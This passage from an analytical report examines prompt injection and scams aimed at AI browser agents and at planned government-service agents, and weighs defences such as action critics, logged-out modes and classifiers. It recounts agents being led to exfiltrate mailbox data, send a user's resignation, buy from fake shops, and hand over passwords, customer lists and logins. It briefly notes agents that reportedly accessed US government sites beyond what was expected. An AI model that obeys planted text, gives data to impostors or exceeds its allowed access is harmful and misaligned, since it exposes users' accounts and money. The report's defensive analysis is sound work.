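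Site lists limit an agent's usefulness less than a ban on crossing between sites, because they can include both sites when a task needs two. They also protect less in such a task. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the mailbox and the bank both belong on the lists, and an instruction planted in the mailbox could affect what the agent does at the bank.

Chrome's other main safeguard is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews every action before the browser performs it. The critic receives the user's goal and a description of the proposed action, but no unfiltered web content. If the action doesn't serve the goal, the critic rejects it and the planning model has to propose a different action. After repeated rejections, the agent can hand the task back to the user. Google Cloud later described the same check for Chrome's auto browse feature.

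The critic would probably have stopped the Comet attack when the agent tried to open the user's mailbox, if not earlier, because opening a mailbox does not help summarize a Reddit post. The altered invoice described in the first section would be harder to catch, because a critic given little besides the proposed payment may be unable to tell that the account number is wrong. Isolation protects the critic from planted text but leaves it with less context than the planning model, as Parker acknowledges.

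Chrome also asks the user for permission before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and sites with medical information, and before it signs in anywhere with a saved password, which the model never sees. The agent is also supposed to pause before it makes a payment or sends a message, though Parker says only that it "will try" to do this. The check on sensitive sites is more dependable because ordinary software compares the address with a list. That check might not have helped the Comet user, who lost data from a mailbox and a Perplexity account, but a pause before the agent posted its reply would have.

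### Logged out, or under supervision

The surest protection against the Comet attack is an agent that isn't logged in to anything. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed to a "logged out mode" and a "Watch Mode" (Fortune, 2025). In logged-out mode, the agent doesn't use the browser's existing cookies and isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts without specific approval, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. An agent in that mode could not have opened the user's Perplexity account page or mailbox, or posted the reply on Reddit. The planted comment might still have misled the model, but the worst result would probably have been a bad summary.

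An agent isolated from the user's logins can't help with a bank account or a tax return. Trail of Bits recommends this isolation as a short-term measure but concedes that it removes much of what makes these browsers attractive. It suggests letting users log in again, inside the agent's separate browser, when a task needs it. This is less convenient, but for a task at a single bank, the agent would hold only that session and couldn't reach the user's mailbox.

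Chaikin and Sahib also proposed that browsers separate agent browsing from ordinary browsing. Summarising a page requires only the page itself, so they wanted to ensure that nobody could start an agent with access to every account by clicking a summary button.

Watch mode is for tasks that do need a login. On certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, the Atlas agent pauses to make sure the user is watching. An attentive user could stop a strange payment, but a user who has to watch the agent pay a bill saves little time. Financial institutions are also the only example OpenAI gives of sites where the pause applies. If it did not apply to webmail, an agent following the Comet instructions would have completed all four steps without a pause. OpenAI says its confirmations and watch mode don't eliminate all risks. A later section considers how well people judge the actions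 that an agent asks them to approve.

In every mode, Atlas also prevents its agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or using other programs on the computer. These limits would not have affected the Comet attack, which needed only reading, clicking and typing.

### Training the agent and checking its actions

The remaining measures are meant to make the agent harder to fool. In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated attacker it had built to find weaknesses in Atlas. The attacker is a language model trained through trial and error (reinforcement learning). It writes a planted instruction, sends it to a simulator that shows how the Atlas agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning, and revises the instruction before making a final attempt. One attack it found used an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office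 reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. This kind of training doesn't make the agent less convenient to use. It might have led Comet's agent to ignore the Reddit comment, but it only reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, and OpenAI didn't say by how much. OpenAI also advises users to give narrow instructions, because a vague request makes it easier for planted text to redirect the agent, but the Comet user's instruction was already very narrow.

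Anthropic has moved furthest towards letting a browser agent work alone. In August 2025 it opened a small pilot of its Chrome extension and said it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Simon Willison, who had criticised the gaps in the bunq report, repeated his prediction from two days earlier that the whole idea of such an extension was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". When Anthropic widened access that November, it said that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk.

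In August 2026 Anthropic made the extension available on every paid plan and stopped requiring users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two checks that replaced those approvals. Small detectors called probes scan each page or email Claude reads and warn the model of likely attacks. A classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

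Either check could have stopped the Comet attack. The probes might have flagged the comment, and the classifier should have flagged opening Gmail as unrelated to a summary. They inconvenience the user much less than logged-out mode, since the agent keeps its logins and interrupts less often than before. But both are trained systems that can make mistakes, and if both miss an attack, the agent still has the user's sessions. In Anthropic's own tests, attacks almost never got past the two together; a later section evaluates such results. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention BioShocking, so it is unclear whether the new checks stop that attack, which LayerX said an earlier patch had not stopped.

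Anthropic's advice to users is more cautious than its test results might suggest. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* said that Claude asks for permission before opening a financial site and isn't allowed to trade stocks. Users can let the password manager 1Password fill in logins so that Claude never sees the password, but this would not have protected the Comet user's code, which was in an email the agent could read. The page also recommends running Claude in a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to banking, healthcare or government accounts, and strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts. Users who do so anyway remain responsible for any transactions it makes.

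## AI agents in government services: the United Kingdom and others

Anthropic advises users to keep its browser agent out of sensitive accounts, including government and bank accounts. The British government is working on its own agent. By late 2026 it had released a chatbot that answers questions and had tried out a careers assistant, but it had set no firm date for an agent that files forms for citizens.

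### The plan and the pilot

The UK government's August 2025 press release *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* described agents that would fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments. When someone moved house, an agent might update their digital driving licence, register them with a new doctor and add them to the right electoral register. Using the agents would be optional. The government said it would continue only if the technology proved safe and reliable at each stage. If it did, a national rollout could start in late 2027.

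In January 2026 Anthropic announced that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had chosen it to help build and pilot an assistant, starting with help for job seekers. The assistant would give careers advice, direct people to training and other services, and remember earlier conversations. Users would control what it remembered.

Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told Parliament in March that the pilot would be "concluding soon" and that an evaluation would follow, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The official roadmap, *GOV.UK app*, is published by the Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that runs the government's main website, GOV.UK. By November it used the past tense for a first pilot, on careers for 16- to 24-year-olds. No evaluation appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the assistant was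 or whether anyone tested it with hostile text.

Rodger's *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys* describes one of the prototypes from GOV.UK AI Studio, a government design team. The prototype asked young people about their goals and constraints, matched their answers to careers data, and wrote each of them a step-by-step plan. One participant said it gave them "enough to go and try". The prototype only gave advice, so the young people had to carry out the steps themselves.

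Other prototypes came closer to acting. *Hello from GOV.UK AI Studio* mentions agents that connect to government systems through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. In *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users*, Kowalczyk describes a test in which an agent chose from a map of GOV.UK services. An agent restricted to such a map is less exposed to malicious text than one that searches the open web, because officials decide which services the map includes. But the map would not protect the agent from a malicious document inside one of those services.

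The team has also considered keeping planning separate from acting. In *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?*, Downs gives the example of someone who compares several retirement scenarios before choosing one. The separation is meant to give people time to think, but it could also improve security if the agent could not submit anything while reading and planning. The user would still have to notice if planted text had distorted the plan.

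### What GOV.UK Chat reads and what it can do

The public can already use GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about government guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS) added it to the GOV.UK app in March 2026 and announced the launch in May (GDS, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had more than 600,000 downloads by July (GDS, *GOV.UK app*, 2026). Users sign in with One Login, the government's shared login, and then choose whether to turn Chat on (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). Chat is still labelled experimental on the app's official page (GDS, *Download the GOV.UK app*, 2025).

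The UK government says its departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with citizens, with a few exemptions such as national security. DSIT states in its record for Chat, *GOV.UK Chat*, that the tool does not make decisions or take actions for users. The record dates from October 2025 and covers a trial with at most 2,000 people, but GDS described Chat in much the same way when the tool launched.

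Chat answers a question in several steps:

1. Software checks the question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects it if it finds any.
2. A search finds relevant passages in about 100,000 GOV.UK pages. GDS selects these from more than 700,000, leaving out documents likely to contain personal data.
3. A Claude model writes an answer from those passages.
4. A language model checks the answer's tone and quality, and whether it gives advice, which Chat is not supposed to do.
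5. The user sees the answer with links to the pages it came from.

This design makes it hard to plant malicious text. Apart from the user's question, Chat reads only what the government has published, so an attacker would first have to get text onto GOV.UK. If the model went wrong, it could mislead the user but could not change a record or submit a form.

The published security tests concern jailbreaking by users. DSIT writes that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and a separate security check found Chat resilient overall but warned that no one could guarantee every jailbreak attempt would fail. Users made 508 jailbreak attempts during two public pilots, and Chat's safeguards stopped all of them, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). That total can include only the attempts the team recognised.

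DSIT's record lists two risks, jailbreaking and inaccurate answers, and does not discuss planted instructions. This omission is understandable because the chatbot reads only official guidance. But the 508 blocked attempts provide almost no evidence of how an agent would handle a malicious document in a citizen's case file.

An agent that fills in forms could not keep most of Chat's protections. It would need the addresses and phone numbers that Chat now rejects, and the ability to submit forms. It would also often have to read documents from outside government. Some people in the pilots already wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which Chat does not offer.

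### What comes next

Under the roadmap, "agentic answers" are due by March 2027. Despite their name, GDS describes these as a better way of answering questions, with an updated design that would let it add more agent features later. GDS gives no date for an agent that files forms.

One planned change that affects security is that Chat will start displaying answers before it has finished generating them. Users in the pilots found the average wait of 10.7 seconds acceptable, but they were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. Currently, the checks can stop a bad answer before anyone sees it. GDS acknowledged in March that showing answers early would mean redesigning some of its safeguards. If a check found a false link or phone number only after it appeared on screen, the user might already have acted on it.

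GDS also plans to use the app to show people their driver and vehicle records and let them manage benefits, and to explore a "government mailbox" that would hold all their official correspondence. It has not said that Chat will read any of this. If Chat did, it could encounter text from outside government, since an official letter may quote an employer or neighbour.

The UK's Government Digital Service wrote in a post about its plans for Chat that it was exploring simple transactions inspired by the "pioneering work" of Diia.AI, the assistant on Ukraine's digital government platform. The post shows that British officials want to build such a service. It does not explain how Diia.AI carries out transactions or guards against planted text, so it is not evidence that such a service is safe.

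Australia's general guidance on agents in government, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, describes agentic systems as having a software layer that controls tool use and builds in human oversight. This design is sensible, but an agency would still have to decide which actions need a person's approval and what the agent may read.

### When the mistake is in an official record

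A mistake in a government account can be harder to reverse than a mistaken bank payment. A bank can often refund the money, although a later section shows that banks and customers may disagree over who bears the loss. If an agent enters the wrong income on a benefit claim, the claimant may lose support while officials investigate. If it changes the bank account that receives the benefit, several payments may go to the wrong place before anyone notices. If a stranger reads a medical or immigration record, the disclosure cannot be undone.

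People who file a tax return or claim a benefit generally have to declare that the information is true, and they may face a penalty if it is not. If an agent altered one figure because of something it read in an attached document, the department would see a false statement from a logged-in citizen. The citizen would need a record of what the agent had read and done to show what had happened, and the department might not have one.

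Case files also contain more text from outsiders than bank accounts do. A transfer description is a line or two, whereas a benefit or housing case may include letters from an employer, a landlord, a doctor or a former partner. Some of these people have an interest in the outcome. Banks can often leave transfer descriptions out of the model's input, but a department cannot leave out a landlord's letter if it has to establish the rent.

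The principle Wang, Ma and colleagues proposed for invoices would help here. An employer's letter may be good evidence of when a job ended, so the agent could use it to fill in that date. The letter has no authority over the account a benefit is paid into, and ordinary software could prevent the agent from taking an account number from it. An employer could still lie about the date, as employers could before there were agents.

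Citizens who distrust a tax authority's AI agent cannot switch to another authority, as they could with a bank. The British plan to make agents optional therefore gives them a real choice only if the service remains easy to use without one.

### Permission for people and for software

Governments already let people act for one another. In *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*, Downs compares AI agents to the charity workers and other helpers whom people rely on for legal or financial problems. Tax and benefit agencies have formal arrangements for such helpers, which often give them less access than sharing a password would.

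In Britain, an accountant authorised by a client deals with the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, through the accountant's own account, so the authority can tell the accountant's actions from the client's. The Department for Work and Pensions can approve an appointee to take responsibility for the claim of someone who cannot manage their own benefits.

The US Internal Revenue Service separates permission to see a taxpayer's records from permission to act for the taxpayer. A taxpayer can use Form 8821 to let a named person or firm see tax information, which is much like giving read-only access to a bank account. To have a qualified representative, such as a lawyer or accountant, deal with the agency on their behalf, the taxpayer uses Form 2848.

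An agent that works in a citizen's logged-in browser fits none of these arrangements. It has no account of its own, so its actions look like the citizen's. The Government Digital Service is introducing passkeys, which replace passwords with a credential stored on the user's device, for One Login's more than 23 million users. Passkeys make it harder for a thief to log in, but they do not show whether a person or an agent is clicking after login.

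Identity standards could eventually give an agent its own credentials. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on how organisations could identify AI agents and control what they may access. The proposal was an early step towards guidance and gave agents no right to represent citizens.

The European Union is introducing digital identity wallets, apps that store people's official credentials and let them choose which details to share. The 2024 regulation behind the wallets covers people and organisations, including people who represent someone else, but does not mention AI agents. A citizen might use a wallet to approve something an agent had prepared, but the regulation does not make the agent the citizen's representative.

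An agent with its own identity could still follow a planted instruction, but a department could limit what that identity is allowed to do. For example, the department could let the agent prepare a claim but not submit it, or prevent it from changing payment details. The department would also have a record of which actions the agent took.

### Agents from outside government

The browser agents described in the previous section can already open any site where their user is logged in, so citizens do not have to wait for an official agent. In November 2026, the four British regulators responsible for competition, financial services, data protection and communications wrote to ministers about personal AI agents. The letter covers the regulators' joint work and what they expect of firms that sell these agents, according to the DRCF (2026), the forum through which they cooperate.

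Tom Loosemore, a former deputy director of GDS, thought the government itself had been too slow. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) wrote that, to his knowledge, no senior official had published a position on outside agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. He noted that the regulators' main concern is harm to consumers. He argued that the rules for agents using public services should not simply follow those for shopping agents, because public services are universal and their decisions can have serious consequences.

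The gap also affects transparency. A department that built its own form-filling agent would normally have to publish a record of how it worked. That requirement applies to central government bodies, so a technology company whose agent filled in the same form would not have to.

### False phone numbers on official sites

Attackers have already used government websites to mislead AI systems, although not by taking over an agent. In July 2025 the security company ZeroFox reported that scammers were uploading PDFs with false customer-service numbers to trusted websites so that search engines and AI assistants would find the numbers and present them as genuine. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* lists several university sites and one belonging to Pennsylvania's gambling regulator.

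In December 2025, Aurascape, another security company, described a similar campaign that placed false airline phone numbers on hacked government and university sites and on YouTube and Yelp. When its researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, the assistant gave them the number of a fraudulent call centre. It gave the same number when they asked about booking a British Airways flight. ZeroFox had reported much the same method five months earlier, though Aurascape believed this was the first real campaign of its kind. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* also found scam PDFs on 14 websites that had probably been hacked, including local government portals.

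The pages contained a false fact instead of an instruction, and the assistants repeated it. Aurascape points out that this is not prompt injection. A filter that looks for commands would miss it, as it would miss the false account number on an invoice in the first section. ZeroFox believes AI systems are more likely to trust information on government and university sites, which would explain why scammers put false information there.

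The reported phone numbers were for private companies, mostly in travel, and ZeroFox and Aurascape, which both sell security services, do not say how many people called the numbers. Still, the cases show that a site with an official web address can host unofficial documents. An agent that needs a department's phone number should take it from a directory the department maintains, not from the first government page a search finds.

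As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a citizen's agent being hijacked inside a government portal. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had accessed US government websites in unexpected ways, but CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data after going rogue* did not attribute this to planted text. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a department that sees an agent's actions as the citizen's own might record a hijacking as an ordinary mistake or a false claim.

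## What attackers have planted on the web, and whether phishing an agent pays

The attacks on bank assistants and logged-in browsers described so far were demonstrations by researchers. Outside of research, people have been putting instructions for AI systems on public web pages since at least 2024, and in 2026 several groups searched for them. They found a lot of planted text, but very little of it was meant to steal money.

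### Counting planted instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the most systematic count. They used software to search about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of public web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Because tutorials and news articles about the attack quote the same phrases, two reviewers sorted the 27,860 matches, judging near-identical ones as a group, and kept only text that worked as an instruction to a machine. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

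The team then looked for similar phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected computers. This brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The extra cases help describe planted text, but only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common it is.

Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the instructions by apparent purpose. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

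| Apparent purpose | Instructions | What the text typically asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Random or endless output |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Leaving personal or copyrighted material alone |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | A reply that gives away an AI reader |
| Unclear | 2,632 | A new task with no obvious aim |
| Manipulating reputations | 1,521 | Praise, citations or recommendations |
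| Stealing data | 13 | The developer's standing rules, or other secrets |

The classification has no heading for unauthorised payments. Only four of the 13 attempts at data theft sought anything other than the developer's rules.

Site owners placed 78.4% of the instructions. Much of this text is part of a dispute between websites and the companies whose software copies their content. Another 20.1% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements. Ordinary users, such as forum commenters, accounted for 1.4%, or roughly 220 instructions.

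That 1.4% matters most for an agent inside a user's account, because the attacks on Comet and bunq also used text that a stranger had written in someone else's service. A site owner who tells scrapers to produce nonsense poses little danger to a bank customer.

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instructions into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of cases. One template appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, nearly always on a single page of each. A filter that recognised a few dozen templates would catch most of what is on the public web today, but it would do much less against an attacker who wrote something new for a particular bank. The planted text also tends to stay in place. Of the pages for which the Internet Archive had a copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained a planted instruction then.

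### How often models obeyed

To test whether the planted text works, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different instructions from their collection and had 13 language models summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. One form was plain text, with all the page's code removed. The other three kept some or all of the page's structure. They were the HTML code, the server's complete response, and an outline of the page as a browser displays it.

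Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of the plain-text runs, compared with 1.1% for both HTML and the outline, and 0.2% for the complete response. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, 8%. About 87% of the instructions in the collection are invisible to a person looking at the page. Plain text probably had a higher rate because it lacks the page's code, which contains clues that a sentence was hidden, so the sentence looks like any other.

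Part of the difference comes from failed runs, which don't show that a model resisted the attack. The model produced an error instead of a usable answer in 20% of runs with HTML and 26% of runs with complete responses, mostly because the page was longer than it could take in. The outline is better evidence that structure helps, because only 3.5% of those runs failed and models still followed the planted instructions far less often than with plain text.

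Commercial models such as GPT obeyed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 runs and pointed it out in a quarter of the 800. In six runs across the whole test, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

These models were writing summaries and had no tools, so the worst possible result was a bad summary. Most of the instructions were also crude. The rates therefore roughly indicate the risk to an AI reading the web in late 2025, but they are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do to an agent that can send payments, which the next section covers.

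### Text that asks for money

Google published its own search in April 2026, also based on Common Crawl. It searched for pages with well-known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether the text was out of place, and had people review the results. It found mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI readers away. A small number of instructions were meant to steal data, and others were meant to delete the files on the reader's computer. Google thought most of these were experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and saw little use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

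The same post reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. Three months is also a short period for judging a trend.

Security companies have found web pages with text meant to make agents spend money. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases. Four of them tried to get money from an agent, one each through a software subscription, a donation, a pair of running shoes, and a $5,000 PayPal transfer. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which appeared in the same week as Google's post according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, lists ten cases found by the security company Forcepoint. These include a donation request on another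 site and the same $5,000 PayPal demand that Unit 42 had found.

Google describes this kind of material as the work of individuals experimenting, which seems to fit most of these pages better than Sewani's reading. Because the PayPal text gives an exact sum, a link and the steps to follow, Sewani concludes that its author meant it for immediate use. But neither Sewani nor Unit 42 reports that any agent paid. The PayPal account also shares its name with one of the two websites that carried the text, which is odd for a thief because it could help identify them. Another of Sewani's cases includes a request for a secret key but also mentions a "flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking competition, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

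The clearest criminal case in either report was a page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page, and the case did not involve an agent's payments. Unit 42, which first reported it in December 2025, knows of no confirmed success against a working ad checker. Still, the seller was running an ordinary scam and had put some effort into the planted text.

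Unit 42 grades severity by the instructions in a text, so a line telling an agent to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. The 14.2% of cases it classifies as data destruction are therefore texts containing destructive instructions, and do not show that any data was destroyed.

Sources also disagree about whether criminals have begun to share tools for this. Sewani takes the repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found much more repetition but no evidence of coordination. The repetition seems more likely to come from site owners copying a joke or a warning from one another, since owners placed most of the text. Google forecasts that attackers will use AI agents to automate their work and lower their costs, which may well happen.

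### What these searches miss

All of these groups searched for known phrases. They would probably miss an attacker who avoids those phrases, writes in another language, puts the words in an image, or only states a false account number. A website can also show one version of a page to AI agents and another to the software that collects pages for an archive. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

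The results also depend on where researchers look. Unit 42 found that 38% of the planted text in its own company's security data was visible, while only a small minority was visible in the web-wide collection.

For banks and governments, the most important gap in the data is text behind a login. Common Crawl contains only pages that anyone can open, so it lacks transfer descriptions, private messages, uploaded invoices and benefit files, as well as most social media. Khodayari and colleagues found relatively little planted text on banking websites, particularly the most popular ones, but that finding covers only the banks' public pages, not what strangers have written to the banks' customers.

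Only the institutions can find out whether their portals contain text aimed at AI agents. A bank could search its transfer descriptions for it, as Commonwealth Bank did for abusive messages. Searching by phrase would have the same problem there as elsewhere, but the bank would be searching text that scans of the public web can't reach. We would learn more about this risk if a few banks published even rough counts than we would from another of those scans.

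### What spam and phishing earn

Criminals will go beyond experiments if attacking agents pays. Google says this too, and adds that until recently even a compromised AI system often could not reliably carry out a malicious action. Nobody has published how much attackers earn from targeting agents, but there is good research on deceiving people by email, which is an older business.

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured what junk email sold. They took over part of the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages so that they led to a copy of an online pharmacy that the researchers ran. Visitors who tried to check out got an error message, so the researchers took no money. The results for 26 days were:

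- The botnet sent 347,590,389 emails.
- Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them.
- The emails led to 10,522 visits to the site.
- 28 visitors tried to buy something, for a total of $2,731.88.

That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails, and $7.86 in sales per million. The researchers cited a market price of just under $80 for sending a million emails, so someone who paid that rate would have spent more than $25,000 to sell less than $3,000 worth of pills. The spam was profitable only for people who could send it much more cheaply, most likely the botnet's own operators. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign's sales at about $7,000 a day, although that estimate is rough because it is based on 28 sales.

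The 28 customers in Spamalytics wanted the goods that the spam advertised. A thief who steals a bank password also has to get the money out. *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2012) argues that this is much harder than getting into the account. A bank can usually reverse a transfer made with a stolen password once the customer disputes it, and in the United States it generally has to refund the customer. The thief therefore needs to turn a reversible transfer into money that nobody can take back.

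A money mule receives the stolen transfer and sends the money on by a method that cannot be reversed. Some mules believe they have a legitimate job working from home. By the time the bank cancels the first transfer, the mule has already sent the money on and owes it. According to Florêncio and Herley, the mule is often the person who loses the money. Mules are hard to recruit and do not last long, so their number limits how much thieves can take. A thief who already has more passwords than mules gains almost nothing by stealing another thousand passwords.

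Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) looks at a different cost, the scammer's time. In an advance-fee fraud, the scammer promises a fortune and asks the victim to pay some charges first. Sending the opening email costs almost nothing, but each person who replies takes hours of correspondence, and most become suspicious before they pay. Herley treats these people as false positives, like those in screening for a rare disease. If a reply leads to payment with probability p, a payment is worth G, and the correspondence costs C, the scammer should continue only when p × G is greater than C. An absurd story about a Nigerian prince raises p because only the most credulous people answer it.

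Reported losses are consistent with these arguments. In its report for 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing, more than for any other crime. Losses from these complaints were about $70 million, less than half a percent of the $16.6 billion total. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or a manager to redirect a payment, led to 21,442 complaints but $2.77 billion in losses, or about $129,000 per complaint. The comparison is imperfect because people choose whether to report, and when phishing was the first step in a larger fraud, the loss may appear under another heading. Still, the large losses were in cases where the victims sent the money themselves.

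### Agents in front of fake shops and login pages

Some old scams work without planted instructions. A fake shop deceives by looking like a real one, and an agent that shops or reads email for its user can be fooled just as a person can.

In 2025 the security company Guardio tried several such scams on Comet. In one test, described in Guardio's *Scamlexity*, a user on a fake Walmart site asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. Guardio ran the test several times but does not say how many. Comet sometimes refused and sometimes asked the user to finish the purchase. In other runs it completed the order and gave the shop the user's saved address and card details.

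Guardio also sent an email made to look like it came from an investment manager at the US bank Wells Fargo. Comet treated the email as a task from the bank, opened its link to a real phishing page, and helped the user log in there. The email came from a newly created personal address, which many people would have found suspicious, but the user never saw the address because the agent had read the message for them.

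By June 2026 agents were better at parts of this. *Phishing for Lobsters* (Varonis, 2026) describes tests of an email agent built on OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents. Varonis built the agent using models from Google and OpenAI and gave it a mailbox of invented business documents. It ran each scam twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with added warnings about phishing.

| Scam | Ordinary instructions | With added warnings |
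| --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider posing as the team leader asks for system passwords | Sent them | Sent them |
| Outsider posing as a colleague asks for the customer list | Sent it | Sent it |
| Email offers a gift card through a false website | Entered invented details, then recognised the scam | Refused |
| Malicious app asks for access to the Google account | Refused | Refused |

The agent recognised a suspicious web address or request for permissions more reliably than many people do, but it gave an outsider details of 247 customers because the message sounded like something a colleague might write. Varonis argues that as agents take over inboxes, crude phishing will become less valuable and messages tailored to one organisation more so. That prediction rests on only four scams, and Varonis sells data security. But the prediction is consistent with the FBI's figures, in which a carefully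 chosen request to a business costs far more than an ordinary phishing email.

Varonis distinguishes these "agent phishing" emails from indirect prompt injection, which disguises a command as data. In its two successful scams, the outsider made an open request and the agent did not check who was asking. Varonis concedes that the line between the two kinds of attack is not always clear. The distinction is useful mainly because a filter that searches for planted instructions would miss a polite request for a customer list.

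In a larger test of false login pages, *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copied 80 real web pages to a local system and added a false invitation to log in. It then gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information. On average across four models, agents went to the false login page in 93% of runs and entered the user's details there in 86%. With nine attempts on each page, the attack worked at least once on every page against every model.

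These rates are probably higher than a user would see. The researchers invented the details and supplied them with the task, so an agent may have assumed it was supposed to use them. A password manager would normally have withheld a saved login from a false page, because it offers one only at the address it belongs to. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were also well behind the best available at the end of the year. However, better models may not automatically solve the problem. Guo and colleagues found that the models differed mainly in how consistently they filled in the form once they had reached it, and the same persistence helps an agent complete real tasks.

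*ScamWorld* (November 2026) tests six models on reconstructions of scam websites of many kinds and in several languages. The agents recognised scams mainly from the text of the pages, and hiding the web address made little difference. This is a weakness, because a scammer can copy a bank's words and design but cannot use its address. Ordinary software that checks the address against a list would give the agent information it otherwise makes little use of. One agent even went along with an investment site that promised a return of 8,000% after 450 days and displayed an invented endorsement by Elon Musk.

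### What changes when the reader is an agent

Spamalytics describes a business in which three-quarters of messages never reached a mail server that would accept them, and hardly anyone clicked on the rest. An agent that sorts its user's inbox reads everything that arrives, including messages the user would have deleted unopened, which removes one of the spammer's largest losses. The message still has to reach someone who uses an agent, and the agent must have access to something valuable and obey the message. The 8% in Khodayari and colleagues' test and the one in 12.4 million in Spamalytics can't be used to calculate how much easier agents are to rob than people, because the first is the rate of spoiled summaries and the second is the rate of attempted purchases.

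Herley's reason why scammers seek out gullible victims is also weaker when the target is an agent. An agent usually acts on a text within minutes or not at all, so nobody has to write to it for weeks. If pursuing each reply takes almost no work, a scammer no longer needs an absurd story to drive sensible people away. Scams aimed at agents may therefore lack the clumsy signs that people have learned to look for, and so may scams aimed at people if an AI system writes the scammer's letters.

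A failed attack may hurt the attacker more when the target is an agent than when it is a person, though. People who see through a scam usually delete it, but a model that detects a planted instruction can report it. In Khodayari and colleagues' test, commercial models flagged a quarter of the planted instructions without being asked. If agents passed such reports to their makers, an attacker who sent the same text to many users would soon reveal it to the company best able to block it.

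Guardio thinks attackers benefit from millions of people using the same few models, because a scammer can practise on a model until a text works, then use it on all of that model's users. LayerX's puzzle page, which worked on six browsers, supports this. Guardio's own results suggest otherwise, since Comet reacted differently to the same fake shop from one run to the next. Users also differ in what they ask, which accounts they have open and what their banks allow, so a text that works once in a demonstration may work on only a fraction of the people it reaches.

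Uniformity also helps the defender. OpenAI could train its browser agent against newly found attacks and send the result to every Atlas user, whereas a person who learns to recognise a scam makes nobody else safer. An incomplete repair helps less, and according to Brave, Perplexity's first repair of Comet was incomplete. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". Even a fix that protects every user may work only until someone finds a different wording.

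An attacker can keep using a malicious text until someone fixes the flaw it exploits. A text sent to a million inboxes is likely to attract attention quickly, while one sent to the accounts departments of 20 companies may not. This is another reason to expect tailored attacks on valuable targets, and Varonis' agent also did worst against such attacks.

### Getting the money out

Hijacking an agent gives a thief access to an account, but Florêncio and Herley argue that access was never what limited theft. The thief also needs an account to receive the money. Whoever planted the $5,000 PayPal demand would have received the payment in an account that PayPal could trace and freeze. A thief who redirected a thousand agents on the same afternoon would need many receiving accounts, because banks would easily notice a thousand customers paying the same strangers. The supply of mules, the people who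 receive and pass on stolen money, limits this kind of theft whether the thief steals passwords or plants text.

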